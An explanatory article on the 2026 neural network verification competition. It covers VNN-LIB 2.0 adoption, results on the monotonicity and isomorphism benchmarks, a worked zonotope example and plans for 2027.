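These two benchmarks therefore barely test how well a tool can prove properties. They are a good test of whether it reads the query correctly, because the organisers run the networks on each counterexample and check that it satisfies the original file. A tool that had mixed up its inputs would probably have failed this check. The six tools reported 426 violations on the four benchmarks, counting each tool's separately, and the organisers accepted all of them.

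The isomorphic benchmark is a better test of proof methods. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 properties and found violations of the other four. PyRAT proved 40, so both tools proved at least 36 of the same properties (40 + 46 − 50). In the earlier test by Alberti and colleagues, every tool ran out of time trying to determine whether two networks with five inputs could differ by more than 0.125. The 2026 results look much better, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. The difficulty depends on how similar the networks are, how large the input region is and how much difference the property allows, none of which is known for the 2026 benchmark.

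PyRAT found none of the four violations in the isomorphic benchmark, while CORA found all four but proved only 28 properties. A user checking whether retraining has changed a network too much could reasonably run both.

### How tools added support

PyRAT's developers extended it for 2026 to accept several inputs, several networks and more complex properties. They attribute its success with these queries to its "relational zonotopic domains". A zonotope describes each value in a network as a centre plus multiples of unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. Different values can share an unknown, which records how they depend on each other.

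A single Relu in two copies of a network shows why this matters. Let both copies receive the same input x = e₁, which ranges from −1 to 1. A common rule for zonotopes describes the two results as

r = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂
r′ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃

where e₂ and e₃ are new unknowns that cover the error of replacing each Relu with a straight line. The two results are always equal, so the true difference is 0. A tool that knows only that each result lies between 0 and 1 allows a difference of up to 1. Subtracting the zonotopes cancels e₁ and leaves 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃, which is at most 0.5. If the tool then splits the input range at zero, both descriptions become exact and the difference is 0. For networks with hundreds of Relus, the new unknowns accumulate, so these queries can still require a lot of splitting.

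Agate's single model for the whole query is a different route. For monotonicity, this model could contain the network twice and compute

s = min(x′ − x, f(x) − f(x′)).

A violation requires the first value to be at least 0 and the second to be above 0. Agate's parser couldn't yet read the second condition, a strict inequality, so Agate probably couldn't have used a correctly written monotonicity file. Agate accepted VNN-LIB 2.0 but did not enter any of the four benchmarks that required it.

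None of the teams' descriptions of their 2026 entries mentions the upgrade help that Daggitt had offered. Vibecheck took two months to build and has results on all four benchmarks, so supporting the new features need not take very long. But its developers had no old property reader to replace, so other teams may find the change harder.

### Was version 2.0 "widely adopted"?

Ladner and colleagues conclude that version 2.0 was "widely adopted by tool proposers". Benchmark authors adopted it, since all 30 benchmarks have 2.0 files, but how widely tools adopted it depends on what counts as adoption. Counting Agate, at least seven of the thirteen tools could read some 2.0 queries. Others may have used the 2.0 files in the regular track, but the results don't record this. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck have results on all four benchmarks that needed the new language.

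Low participation in the extended track explains part of this. Regular-track benchmarks have results from 9.3 tools on average, whereas the two extended benchmarks with 1.0 files have results from four and five. Six tools (ACT, Agate, Bright, NeuralSAT, nnenum and SobolBox) have no extended benchmark listed, so their absence from the four 2.0-only benchmarks doesn't prove that they couldn't read the files.

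However, the two extended benchmarks with 1.0 files are difficult for other reasons. The Collins Aerospace network has 1.2 million inputs, and the other benchmark uses less common operators. ACAS Xu networks are small, and all thirteen tools have results on the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark, but only five have results on the monotonic version and four on the isomorphic one.

n2v provides the clearest sign that the new queries were an obstacle for some tools. Its developers entered it in all benchmarks, and it solved 118 ordinary ACAS Xu instances. It also solved 39 cruise control instances, so it could evidently read 2.0 files. Yet it has no results on either benchmark with two networks per query, even though four other tools found all 50 violations of monotonicity. The likeliest explanation is that n2v couldn't yet handle queries with more than one network. PyRAT's absence from Smart Turn is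 harder to explain, since its developers say that it supports several inputs. It may have lacked an operator or run out of time.

"Widely adopted" is therefore a fair description of the format's use in the files that benchmark authors provide, but it overstates how well the tools support it. Teams had little reason to add more support in the first year if they competed only in the regular track. NeuralSAT's team ignored all four benchmarks, lost no points there as a result, and finished fourth. In the extended track, the same benchmarks were worth 400 of the 600 points.

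### A database of what each tool supports

The VNN-LIB Solver Database is meant to make each tool's limits public, which would make missing results easier to interpret. To add a tool, its developer proposes a new directory in the database's public repository, with an installation script and a short file that gives the tool's author and location. An automated job then posts the tool's reported capabilities as a comment on the proposal, so everyone can see them before the maintainers accept it.

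Each release of a tool has its own directory, so someone trying to repeat an old result should be able to look up what a 2026 version supported, even after its developers have released a newer one. The records are in a single data file, which other programs can also query through a web interface. The description of the search package, `vnnfilter`, doesn't list the registered tools.

The search ignores any criterion that the user leaves out, so someone who asks only for polynomial arithmetic may get a tool that can read the cruise control properties but doesn't support one of the network's operators. Listing every feature that a benchmark uses is safest. The competition results are still a useful check, because they show whether a tool with reported support for a feature has ever solved an instance that uses it.

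### Plans for 2027

The organisers aim to move fully to VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027 and to use its standard command line. At present, each team's run script receives one network file, one property file and a time limit. This is awkward for an isomorphic query, which needs two network files and a way to match each file to a name in the query. Ladner and colleagues don't explain how the 2026 scripts handled this. A standard command line would let every tool receive several networks in the same way, and the organisers could use its `supports` command to check in advance which benchmarks a tool can attempt.

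Without 1.0 files, all tools would again start from the same property file. Authors could also remove workarounds such as LinearizeNN's extra layer. Tools like SobolBox would need an updated parser or, where possible, a way to convert the new files to the old form.

The voting rules could still keep queries that need the new features out of the main ranking. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and none of the four 2.0-only benchmarks reached that share in 2026. Six of the thirteen tools, just under half, could solve instances from these benchmarks. If developers vote mainly for benchmarks that their tools can handle, one or two more tools that support these queries could be enough to bring such benchmarks into the regular track.
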